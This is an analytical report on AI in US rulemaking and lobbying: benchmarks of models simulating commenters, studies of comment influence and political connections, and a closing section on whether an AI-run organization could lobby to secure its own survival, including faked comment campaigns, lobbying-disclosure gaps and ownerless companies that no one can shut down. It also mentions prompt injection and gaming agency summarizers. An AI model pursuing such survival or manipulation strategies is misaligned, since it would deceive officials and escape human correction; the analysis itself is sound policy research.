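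On this measure, four of the five models had their lowest agreement rate with labor unions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 26 percent for union claims and 47 percent for claims from government commenters, its highest rate for any group. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5, at 61 percent for union claims and 68 percent for industry claims. The researchers report that other human commenters also agreed with unions least. That finding seems to rest on very few pairs, since advocacy organizations ranked last among groups with at least ten pairs.

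The models also argued differently from people, as the figures for GPT-5 mini show:

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Telling the models to write as a union member brought the OpenAI models only a few points closer to what unions had actually said, but it brought the Meta models 10 to 18 points closer. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules helped more than assigning it any such role, raising the share of its claims that matched a real one from 18.1 to 24.7 percent. The researchers concluded that the models lacked information about what each group wanted, and that instructions could not supply it.

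They infer that a model summarizing 100,000 comments might also drift toward procedure and give the agency "what the median lawyer would have said". The benchmark did not test this. Its models had to guess what people would object to, whereas a model writing a summary is given the objections. The newest model tested, GPT-5, was also more than a year old when the study came out.

The researchers' own results give some grounds for confidence in using models to read comments. Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found about 95 percent correct. The software also recovered 88 percent of roughly 1,200 links that Handan-Nader had found between net neutrality comments and the FCC's replies.

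Only about 71 percent of the comments yielded usable text, partly because the software could not read some PDF files. Companies and experts often send their longest comments as attachments, so an agency with the same problem could miss some of its most detailed evidence. Researchers could test fairness directly by giving a model a docket whose contents they already knew, then counting how many of each group's points reached the summary.

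### When models write the comments and read them

AI models may soon do most of the writing in a rulemaking, for both the agency and the commenters. Ascher describes a ProPublica report that the Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that officials expect staff to do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". A company's model could then comment on a proposal that another model drafted, and the department's software could sort the comment.

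Machine reading would greatly reduce the delay that a flood of comments can cause, because 300,000 different comments would no longer take twelve years of reading. Officials would still have to decide which points have merit. They would learn little from a comment that a model wrote from the proposal alone, since they could get the same criticism from a model themselves. Facts from outside the proposal, such as what a rule would cost a particular factory, would be more useful.

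A model that reads comments might also favor those written in the procedural style that models tend to use. Its summary could then give less space to a nurse's plain account of her ward than to a polished but empty letter. This is a guess, since DOCKET did not test how models rank comments, but it would be easy to check by giving a model the same facts in both styles.

Wording can affect machine summaries in other ways. Ascher notes that language models may handle long, complex documents poorly and tend to give answers that fit the assumptions in a request. An official who asks for evidence that a rule is workable may therefore get a more favorable summary than one who asks for objections. Security researchers have shown that models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they process, a weakness known as prompt injection.

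An organization could try to exploit such weaknesses by testing many versions of a comment on its own model and filing the one that fared best in the model's summaries. The simulated lobbyists in the LobbyLens study did something similar when they used a critic's explanations to hide a client's interest. The organization could not see an agency's system, so it is uncertain how well this would work there.

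Staff could guard against misleading or incomplete summaries by comparing those from different models and reading the original of any comment they rely on. These precautions would catch a misleading summary of a prominent comment more easily than an unusual point that every summary omitted.

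## What political influence has gained for firms

A comment helps a company only if the rule changes and the change is worth something to the company. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Political scientists compare comments with final rules, while economists compare firms that have political ties or pay lobbyists with firms that don't. Their results suggest that detailed comments sometimes make a rule more favorable to the sender, and that governments rescue firms with political ties more often than firms without them.

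### Campaign letters at the Environmental Protection Agency

In 2015 the head of the EPA, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that 87.1 percent of more than a million comments supported the agency's proposal on federally protected waters. About 90 percent of the comments had come from mass comment campaigns, mostly run by environmental groups, and the final rule favored those groups' position.

That outcome was not typical. *Lost in the Flood?*, a 2019 working paper by Balla, Beck and colleagues, compared 1,049 campaigns aimed at 22 important EPA rules from the Obama years with a sample of 417 comments that companies and other organizations had filed on the same rules. Coders recorded whether each final rule was stricter or more lenient than the proposal on five points, such as deadlines and monitoring, and whether each comment had asked for that change.

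| | Mass comment campaigns | Comments from organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the EPA's response document | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of points on which the rule moved as requested | 26% | 42% |
| Came from groups that generally want strict rules | 68% | 19% |

The EPA acknowledged comment campaigns about as often as other comments but discussed them much less. One power company's comment on wastewater came up 154 times.

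The last row of the table shows the study's main weakness. Most campaigns came from environmental groups seeking stricter rules, while most of the organizations' comments came from regulated industries seeking leniency. The gap between 26 and 42 percent could therefore reflect who was asking rather than how they asked, and in one of the three regressions it was no longer statistically significant. The scoring also counts any change in the direction a comment requested as a success, even if the agency had other reasons for making it. More than a third of the campaigns concerned a single rule, the Clean Power Plan.

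Outcomes matched industry's requests more often than those of groups that wanted strict rules, even though the administration largely shared those groups' aims. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of letters changed the rules.

### Business comments

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known evidence that business comments influence federal rules more than other comments do. It covers over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses helped predict how the final rules differed from the proposals, and the rules moved further in business's favor when businesses filed a larger share of the comments. Businesses filed 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups filed 6 percent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

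One explanation for this pattern is that the comments influenced the rules. Another is that the companies had also met the regulators, and that those meetings changed the rules instead. In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of the research, Yackee (2018) cautions that most studies of this kind use observational data, which makes it hard to say what caused what.

Her review gives two reasons why business might do better even without private meetings. The costs of a rule often fall on a few industries while its benefits are spread thinly across the public, so those industries have more reason to comment. Businesses also tend to submit technical arguments, which agency experts appear to take more seriously than moral or personal ones. But in her own study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, business influenced some rules and did not dominate, perhaps because state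 and local officials gave the agency other information.

Lobbying outside the comment period can have considerable influence. Lobbyists who talk to regulators before a proposal appears seem to help put some ideas on the agenda and keep others off it. The White House can also change a rule during its final review. For rules that interest groups lobbied the White House about from 2005 to 2011, the text changed by an average of 18 percent during that review. A study that compares only the proposal with the final rule would miss the early lobbying and could attribute the White House's changes to comments.

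### Small changes and borrowed wording

Agencies often discuss a comment without making the requested change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment.

Agencies seem more willing to make changes that require little of them. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. A clarification can still be valuable to a company that would otherwise have to guess whether a rule covers its product.

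More direct evidence of influence comes from final rules that contain a commenter's own words. Spangher and colleagues matched comments with provisions that agencies had changed or added after the comment period. For modified provisions, agencies copied wording from 10.8 percent of the matched comments into the rule and paraphrased another 11.8 percent. For new provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

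These percentages don't measure an average comment's chance of success, because they cover only comments on provisions that changed. A language model made the judgments, and people who checked 70 of its decisions about borrowed wording confirmed 80 percent of them. Even a correct match doesn't prove that the wording came from the comment, since a company may have proposed the same sentence in a meeting.

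### Counting obligations instead of rules

A long proposal can contain hundreds of separate requirements, and an agency can change one without changing the others. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, therefore studied individual obligations, such as a deadline, an emissions limit or a reporting duty. They used GPT-5 to extract 12,243 obligations from EPA rules proposed between 2010 and 2022 and to link them to 70,075 comments. Separate software then compared each obligation with the final rule to see whether the agency had kept, edited, modified or dropped it.

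The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Part of this gap seems to come from differences between rules, since a controversial rule may both attract more comments and change more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones. But the data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly triple the odds, so comments may have made no difference.

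Comments cannot explain most of the revisions. Commenters addressed only 684 obligations, or 5.6 percent, and obligations with five or more commenters accounted for less than 2 percent of all revisions. The EPA rewrote thousands of obligations that no comment had addressed. White House review, the threat of lawsuits and staff changing their minds are all plausible reasons.

The EPA was also about as likely to revise an obligation that commenters opposed as one they supported. It revised 62.3 percent of obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that agencies treat comments as votes. The study did not record whether revisions gave commenters what they wanted, so it doesn't show which side prevailed.

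Fan and Yao found that organizations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only reworded, but on only 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. Although this seems to contradict the claim that business does better, it cannot be used to test Yackee and Yackee's finding about business, because Fan and Yao counted companies and environmental groups together. The result also depends heavily on how organizations were identified. Government data did not identify the commenters' organizations, so Fan and Yao inferred them from the titles of comments. Under a stricter method, organizations were the majority on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for any comparison.

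### Nonprofits that echo their donors

An official has good reason to discount what a company says about its own regulation, but may trust a charity that says the same thing. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the company funds the charity. They combined comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large American companies. The grants are legal but hard to trace, so an agency would have had trouble seeing these links.

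In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The estimate compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, so it accounts for pairs that always comment on the same rules, such as oil companies and energy think tanks. The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors' comments more closely than other nonprofits' did, especially in the year after a donation.

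When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer in language to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company. This is evidence that the agency paid attention to the comment, but not that it decided in the company's favor, because an agency that rejects an argument at length will also use much of the argument's vocabulary.

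Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may change their position for money, or companies may fund nonprofits that already agree with them and need help to afford commenting. The second explanation is more innocent, but it requires companies to find the right nonprofits just as a particular rule comes up. Even then, an official who doesn't know about the grant will mistake a subsidized comment for an independent one.

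Individual cases fit either explanation. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave a million dollars to a dentists' association, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence unclear. A leaked email shows that Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller Roundup, understood the value of having others speak for it. One of its executives wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

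Companies may spend a good deal on such messengers. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by four of the same economists, estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would equal 35 percent of federal lobbying spending.

A language model could write a nonprofit's comment, but the comment's value comes partly from the nonprofit's name and reputation. Support from varied organizations seems to help for the same reason. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies were more likely to change rules when comments came from coalitions of different kinds of groups. Opponents of the South Coast appliance rules recruited such a coalition.

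### The comments that go with changes

Together, these studies suggest that a comment is most likely to succeed if it identifies a particular provision, proposes a change the agency can make without abandoning its policy, and gives technical reasons. It also helps if someone other than the company makes the same request. Companies and their lawyers write many such comments. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organized interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed to prepare the record for a lawsuit.

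Some evidence suggests that a comment's content can matter more than its sender's rank. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The Commission cited better comments more often, but it did not cite committee chairs or members of the majority party more often than others. Political support may still matter for the decision itself. *Policy Influence*, a chapter on public pressure campaigns, finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilize more members of Congress, and that those members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions. But coalitions may recruit legislators mainly when they expect to win, so this pattern doesn't prove that the legislators caused the success.

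Much of this evidence may be out of date. Fan and Yao's exploratory results suggest that the link between comments and revisions was strongest for rules proposed from 2010 to 2015 and weakest for those finalized under Trump. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that the administration has since restricted public participation in broad and new ways.

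### Separating influence from other advantages

Comparing firms that lobby with firms that don't is a poor way to find out whether influence helps firms survive. Large firms lobby more and, for reasons unrelated to politics, also fail less often. A well-run firm may be good at both managing its debts and dealing with officials. Both patterns would make lobbying look more useful than it is.

Financial trouble can make lobbying look less effective than it is. A firm close to bankruptcy has a strong reason to ask the government for help, so many lobbying firms could fail even if lobbying saved some of them. Economists call this a selection problem, because firms that seek influence differ from other firms before they gain any. Studies of politically connected firms and firms that lobby use several imperfect methods to address it.

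### Bailouts of connected firms

Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, compared each of 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries with a firm that had no known connection but was of similar size and from the same country and industry. They counted a firm as connected if one of its top officers or large shareholders was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament, or was close to a leading politician.

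Between 1997 and 2002, governments bailed out 11.3 percent of the politically connected firms (about 51) and 4.4 percent of the matched firms without connections (about 20). The gap was especially large in countries whose governments were receiving money from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank.

Matching controls fairly well for the advantage of size, but it cannot ensure that two firms are equally healthy or equally important to the country. Connected firms may have needed help more often, or employed more people in sensitive places. Among bailed-out firms, the connected ones performed worse than the others, at the time of the rescue and afterwards. This makes it less likely that governments chose them for their prospects, though a government worried about unemployment might also rescue a hopeless firm.

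The study shows that connected firms received bailouts, which can keep a company in business, but it doesn't show how many would have closed without them. Some of these firms might have found private lenders, and others may have failed later even with the bailout.

### Rescue funds for American banks

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury bought shares in hundreds of banks through its Troubled Asset Relief Program. In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) collected data on which banks had applied, so they could compare approved applicants with rejected ones. A list of recipients alone would not have distinguished rejected banks from those that never applied.

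The study covered several kinds of political connection, including directors with government experience, a headquarters in an influential legislator's district, lobbying, and campaign contributions. Connected banks were more likely to receive money, after allowing for their size and financial condition. In a 2009 draft, banks with an executive on the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank were 31 percent more likely to get funds, and those with ties to a member of a House finance committee were 26 percent more likely.

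The government's investments in banks with well-connected directors did worse than its other investments. They should have done at least as well if good management had both attracted those directors and made the banks deserve the money. The difference is good evidence of favoritism, though not conclusive, since officials could have honestly overestimated banks they knew.

The study offers less evidence about survival because the program was officially for basically sound banks. Many recipients would have stayed open without the money, which gave them cheap capital in a bad year.

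### Lobbying by firms in distress

The stimulus act of February 2009 offered a test of whether firms lobby more when they are in trouble. Congress passed the $787 billion package within weeks of its introduction, suddenly giving firms a large amount of public money to compete for. In *Corporate Distress and Lobbying*, Adelino and Dinc (2014) measured the health of nonfinancial firms by the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a firm defaults on its debts. The price is higher when investors think default is more likely.

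Firms with higher prices lobbied more on the stimulus, which is direct evidence that weakness leads to lobbying. A simple comparison of failure rates could therefore underestimate what lobbying achieves. Firms that spent more on lobbying were also more likely to receive stimulus funds.

The second finding is harder to interpret. A construction company that expected to qualify for road contracts had more reason to lobby than a company with nothing to sell to the government, and it would have been more likely to win money even without lobbying. Credit default swaps also exist mainly for large companies with a lot of debt, so the study provides little evidence about small or new firms. The study did not establish that the stimulus money saved any of the recipients.

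### Italian firms that employ politicians

Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, come closest to measuring firms' survival. They combined Italian records of firms, workers, elections and patents from 1993 to 2014, and counted a firm as connected while it employed a local politician, who might help it get permits or deal with other bureaucracy.

Politically connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and number of employees grew faster, but their productivity did not. If firms had hired politicians because they were already becoming more efficient, productivity should have risen too, so the result suggests that connections helped firms grow without making them more efficient.

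The study also used close local elections. When a few votes decide which party governs, firms that employ a politician from the winning side should otherwise resemble those that employ one from the losing side. A difference that appears after the vote probably comes from the connection to the party in power. This comparison confirmed the pattern of growth without higher productivity. It deals with selection much better than matching does, but it applies only to places with close races, and the evidence on survival seems to depend more on ordinary comparisons between firms.

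Market leaders were the most likely to employ politicians but relatively unlikely to innovate. The study calls this a "leadership paradox". Political connections may substitute for innovation, since a firm that can count on local officials has less need of a better product. They could also make it harder for rivals to replace the firm, so it may survive at the expense of more productive competitors.

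### The 22,000 percent return

The most quoted figure for the return on lobbying comes from one tax break. In 2004 Congress let American companies bring home foreign profits for a single year at a tax rate of about 5 percent instead of 35 percent. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the provision. Those companies spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $220 for every dollar spent.

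The calculation overstates what the companies gained from lobbying. It attributes the entire tax break to lobbying, as if Congress would certainly have refused it otherwise. It also assumes that without the break the companies would have brought the same profits home and paid the full rate, when many would have left the money abroad. And it covers only a successful campaign, while a fair average would include companies that lobbied for other tax breaks and got nothing.

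The study does not really solve the selection problem either. Companies with the largest profits abroad had the most to gain from lobbying, but they would have saved the most even if others had done the lobbying. More than 800 companies used the tax break, so most of those that benefited were not among the 93.

Still, lobbying could have been worth its cost without being decisive. At a return of $220 per $1 spent, raising the chance of passage by less than half a percentage point would have been enough for the companies as a group to break even.

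Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, modeled how spending by firms on both sides of each energy policy changed its chance of becoming law in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. The effect was very small, but the policies were worth so much that the average return on lobbying still exceeded 130 percent. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what each policy was worth, but it is far more believable than 22,000 percent.

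### Why firms do not spend more

If a dollar of lobbying really earned $220, companies should keep spending until the next dollar earned little more than a dollar, but they spend far less than that. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) raised a similar puzzle about campaign money and concluded that contributions buy much less than people think, and that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics.

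That explanation works better for individual donors than for companies that pay lobbyists year after year. Another explanation is that the high figures are averages. The first lobbyist a company hires may get its problem noticed, while the tenth repeats what the others have said. Opponents can also hire their own lobbyists, so that both sides spend more for little gain.

Free riding probably explains much of the puzzle. A company that pays to win a tax break open to everyone bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Free riding should matter less for a contract or a bailout, which goes to one firm.

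Starting to lobby is also expensive. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014) found in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* that few firms lobby, and that those that do are mostly large and tend to continue from year to year. When a change in the limit on skilled-worker visas gave many companies a new reason to lobby, most of the response came from companies that already lobbied on other issues. This is consistent with firms having to find lobbyists, learn the procedures and get to know officials before they can lobby. Language models could reduce some of these costs, but mainly those of reading and writing.

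Firms may also spend more on influence than lobbying reports show. If politically motivated charity added 35 percent to the cost in the tax case, the return would fall from about $220 to about $160 per dollar, leaving most of the puzzle unexplained. Free riding, startup costs and inflated estimates seem to explain more.

### Personal ties, money, jobs and text

None of these studies cleanly separates what firms gain through written text from what they gain by other means, but the strongest evidence on rescue and survival concerns personal ties, which a language model cannot supply. In the bailout study, connected firms had a politician among their owners or managers, and in the Italian study, they employed one. The bank study included lobbying and contributions, but also directors' backgrounds and legislators' districts.

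Studies of lobbyists' pay give a rough idea of what a political connection is worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 percent. Their skill at writing and arguing hadn't changed, so the lost revenue is a fair estimate of what clients had been paying for that one relationship. The remaining 76 percent wasn't all payment for expertise, since lobbyists usually know more than one person in government.

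In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared the value of lobbyists' connections with that of their expertise. They found that when politicians changed committees, lobbyists who knew them often followed them to new subjects, which an expert in one subject would have little reason to do. Some lobbyists did seem to be experts whom both parties consulted, but connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise.

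Money helps people get access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked congressional offices for meetings between its members and their representatives. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request revealed that the members were campaign donors. Both requests could be equally well written, so the difference came from the donations.

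The political value of a firm's jobs is harder to measure. A government may rescue a large employer because it fears the layoffs, even if no one at the firm knows a minister. Matching firms by size removes part of this effect, but two firms of equal market value can employ very different numbers of people. A letter can remind officials of the jobs at stake, but the argument is convincing only if the firm actually employs those people.

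Written comments probably matter most for the details of rules, where agencies clarify definitions and sometimes adopt a commenter's wording. A model could write much of these comments if the company supplied the facts. The comment studies did not follow companies after the rules took effect, so it is unknown how much the changed wording was worth to them or whether it kept any in business. To find out, researchers could identify the companies that proposed the borrowed phrases Spangher and colleagues found, then compare those companies' later costs and survival with those of similar companies whose proposals the agency rejected.

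## Whether an AI-run organization could secure its own survival this way

An AI-run organization could lobby against a rule that threatened its business, as other companies do, but with software doing the work. The argument that it could keep itself alive this way makes five claims:

1. Language models make comments, letters and briefing papers cheap.
2. An AI-run organization can produce and send them without human staff.
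3. Some of this material changes rules.
4. Favorable rules help the organization survive.
5. Organizations that lobby this way therefore become more common, even if nobody intends it.

All five have to be true. There is very good evidence that AI can produce text cheaply, and some evidence that comments change the details of rules and that governments rescue companies with political ties. There is almost no evidence about organizations run by AI, and much of the argument therefore relies on analogy and arithmetic.

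### What half a cent buys

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A 200-word comment takes about 270 tokens of output, and the instructions and background might take 1,000 tokens of input. The comment then costs

(1,000 × $2 + 270 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0047,

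or just under half a cent. At that price, 8.5 million comments would cost about $40,000. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on the same number in 2017, or about 50 cents each.

Text was a small part of that $4.2 million, however, and the $40,000 leaves out most of what a campaign needs:

- A forger has to buy, steal or invent names and addresses.
- An honest campaign has to find people and get their consent. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people to produce about 20,000 emails in Southern California.
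- Meetings with officials depend on relationships, which take years to build or a high fee to hire.
- Donations cost the same whoever writes the accompanying letter.
- Forgery carries legal risk. The six lead generators that settled with New York paid about 64 cents for each net neutrality comment they had supplied, though the settlements also covered other conduct.

The saving is much larger for long technical comments, which agencies are more likely to act on. At the same prices, a model could read 100,000 tokens of proposed rule and company records and write a 15,000-token comment for 35 cents, or produce twenty complete drafts for $7. A lawyer who spent 60 hours on the comment at $500 an hour would charge $30,000. The company would still need facts that the agency lacks and would have to check the result, though an AI-run company might well keep its costs and sales in a form that a model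 can read.

### Access, donations and jobs

In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, an essay published soon after ChatGPT came out, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier imagine software that could work out which member of Congress has the most influence over a tax provision, which interest group that member listens to, and perhaps how large a donation the group would need. Human lobbying firms tend to work in a single state because laws and procedures differ so much, but software might lobby in all fifty at once. Sanders and Schneier concluded that the best strategies would still require money and insiders "who can walk the halls of the legislature".

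An AI-run company with revenue could pay for some of the lobbying that depends on personal ties. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks, so such a company could presumably hire a lobbyist too. But a well-connected lobbyist has no reason to charge it less than anyone else, so it would have no cost advantage in this kind of lobbying.

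An AI-run organization would also have less to offer politicians. A legislator who would fight for a factory with 2,000 workers has little reason to fight for a company that employs nobody in the district. Donations would be harder to arrange. Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates for Congress, so companies collect donations from managers and shareholders through political action committees. A company without human managers could ask only its shareholders. It could still give its own money to a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums for political advertising but may not donate to candidates.

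### Why a count stops informing officials

An AI-run organization without connections might try to compensate by sending officials a large number of letters. How much an official can learn from the letters depends on how likely they would have been to arrive if the claim they support were false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving the letters if the claim is true divided by the chance of receiving them if it is false. The official can then multiply their earlier odds for the claim by this ratio to get the new odds.

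Suppose a city councilwoman thinks a proposal is equally likely to have broad support or very little. If no emails were fake, she would receive 10,000 supportive ones in 60 percent of cases with broad support and 6 percent of cases with little. That many emails would be 10 times as likely if support were broad, so they should move her from even odds to 10 to 1, or 91 percent confidence that support is broad.

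Now suppose that companies fake 10,000 emails in a share f of all cases, whatever the public thinks. The ratio becomes

[f + (1 − f) × 0.60] / [f + (1 − f) × 0.06].

| Cases with faked emails | Chance of 10,000 emails if support is broad | Chance if there is little support | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence in broad support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |
| 20% | 68% | 25% | 2.7 | 73% |
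| 95% | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 51% |

Companies use expensive fakes only if a lot is at stake, but when fakes are almost free, the main reason not to send them is fear of getting caught. If most companies lose that fear, the councilwoman learns practically nothing from 10,000 emails, even if 10,000 real residents wrote them. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst expect a similar problem on social media, where coordinated AI agents could fake a majority.

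Farrell and Schneier predicted in 2021 that fakes would discredit public comments entirely. They pointed out that this would ruin the companies that sell fake grassroots support, because nobody would believe their claims of public support. It would also strengthen lobbyists who can prove who they are. An AI-run organization would be in the same position as those companies. Fake support works best while it is rare, but its low price makes it attractive to every organization.

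### Arguments that officials can check

Well-argued comments may hold their value better because staff can check the arguments. If a comment warns that a definition in a proposed rule would accidentally cover hearing aids, for example, staff can read the definition to see whether it would. If 90 percent of sound objections and 5 percent of unsound ones pass such a check, passing gives a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of the objection being sound, however little effort it took to write.

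AI-generated comments can still do harm by adding bad objections. If half of all objections are sound, one that passes the check is sound about 95 percent of the time. If only a tenth are sound, the figure falls to 67 percent, and staff have to check five times as many objections to find each good one. Some claims are also hard to verify from outside, such as a company's estimate of its own costs. Officials then have to consider whether the company has been truthful before, and a new AI-run company would have no such record.

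Courts have to judge arguments one at a time, and they are already receiving many more of them. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes two unpublished papers on US civil courts, which found that people without lawyers were filing far more with the help of AI but that their success rates stayed low. At the same success rate, twice as many filings would still produce twice as many wins. An organization that could draft objections for $7 each and lost 99 out of 100 would spend $700 on drafting per win, which it might find acceptable.

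Agencies do not charge anyone for a bad comment, but a hopeless filing can be expensive in court. An Australian tribunal ordered a former Aldi employee to pay 1,230 Australian dollars after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a claim he should have known would fail.

### Invented references in the Australian parliament

Committees of Australia's parliament invite written submissions from the public. Guardian Australia found that a growing number of AI-written submissions cite nonexistent studies, and that some of this material reached committee reports, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026). At least 39 submissions had apparently invented references, and more than 100 contained web links with ChatGPT's tag, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk's *مراجع وهمية بأسماء باحثين حقيقيين* (2026). The tag suggests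 that someone found the link through ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the submission.

One submission to an inquiry on family violence and suicide credited the psychologist Divna Haslam with a paper that does not exist and misrepresented her team's findings. Its author, Drilldown Reports, told Guardian Australia that it had used AI for research and had failed to upload a corrected version because of human error. Google's AI summary described the invented paper as if it were real. AGI reports that in some cases Google's summary and ChatGPT both cited a submission as the source for the false reference it contained. Staff who check references with an AI tool could therefore get false confirmation.

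Rainforest Reserves Australia, a conservation charity that opposes renewable energy projects, is a closer parallel to an organization that lobbies by software. It made an AI-assisted submission to a Senate inquiry into misinformation about climate and energy. The submission described nonexistent wind farms and cited nonexistent academic articles, according to *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, a commentary from the Australian National University. When reporters asked about its use of AI, the group sent a 1,500-word reply, then acknowledged that AI had helped generate the reply as well.

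Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists submission 14 under the group's own name. The entry includes responses by the academic Robert Brulle and the Australian Conservation Foundation, a large environmental group, to adverse comments about them. The committee published 243 submissions, according to Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*.

The claim that AI helped write many of the group's submissions is harder to confirm. Rainforest Reserves Australia's *Submissions to Government* lists submissions going back to December 2022 and credits a volunteer, Anne S. Smith, with writing on the group's behalf, but it does not indicate which ones involved AI. The earliest are dated within days of ChatGPT's release, so a person may well have written some of them unaided.

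Because the group acted openly, senators could question it. At a hearing, they asked its representative, a former political editor at the national broadcaster, about inaccurate claims and undisclosed funding, according to RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?*. An AI-run organization would have to find a person to answer such questions. If it sent nobody, the committee would have good reason to ignore its submission. There is no evidence that the group's false references changed any decision, but the wider investigation suggests that text can reach an official report without anyone checking its sources.

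### Who may file and who must register

An AI system probably cannot comment on a US rule in its own right, because the Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "persons", and Kolt notes that AI agents lack legal personhood. But this is hardly an obstacle if the agent runs a corporation, which can file comments like any other company. California's new law could make filing through a corporation harder in state proceedings.

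Suing over a rule takes more human help than commenting on it, because a corporation can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer. An AI-run company could spend half a cent on a comment that threatens a lawsuit, but it would need to hire a lawyer to file the suit.

Lobbying disclosure law has a larger gap. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organization that lobbies on its own behalf has to register only if it employs a lobbyist, and the Act defines a lobbyist as an individual. If an AI system emailed congressional staff without any employee taking part, the organization would apparently have no lobbyist and no duty to register, however many emails the system sent. Even if the emails were attributed to the employee who set up the system, that employee would probably spend too little time on lobbying to count as a lobbyist.

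No court appears to have decided this question. Congress could close the gap by basing registration on how much an organization spends or how many officials it contacts, instead of on what its employees do. A spending threshold alone might not work, because an organization could automate many contacts and still spend less than the threshold.

### Companies without human managers

A company run by AI usually has a human owner, who can close it. The law professor Shawn Bayern, who wrote *Autonomous Organizations*, has argued that American company law could allow a company with no people in it. Its founder would set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and withdraw as its last member. The company could go on owning property and signing contracts.

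Critics reply that legislators never meant to allow this and that courts would not accept it. Laws in many states also dissolve a company after 90 days without members. Bayern has suggested avoiding such rules by having two companies own each other. None of this seems to have been tested in court.

The dispute matters more for survival than for lobbying. A program can file comments as freely under an owner who never interferes as it could with no owner. But an owner can still sell the company, take out its money or shut it down when it stops making a profit, and good lobbying would not prevent any of that. A company with no owner would depend directly on the law that lets it exist, so it would have more to gain from influencing that law than an ordinary company does.

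Governments would also find such a company harder to punish. Farrell and Schneier want criminal penalties for organizations that fabricate citizens' views and liability for businesses that hire them. A fine would still work against a company without managers if it had assets, but there would be nobody to imprison. Kolt lists other possible penalties, including disabling, modifying or destroying an AI agent, but he doubts they would deter agents, whose motives may differ from those of people or corporations.

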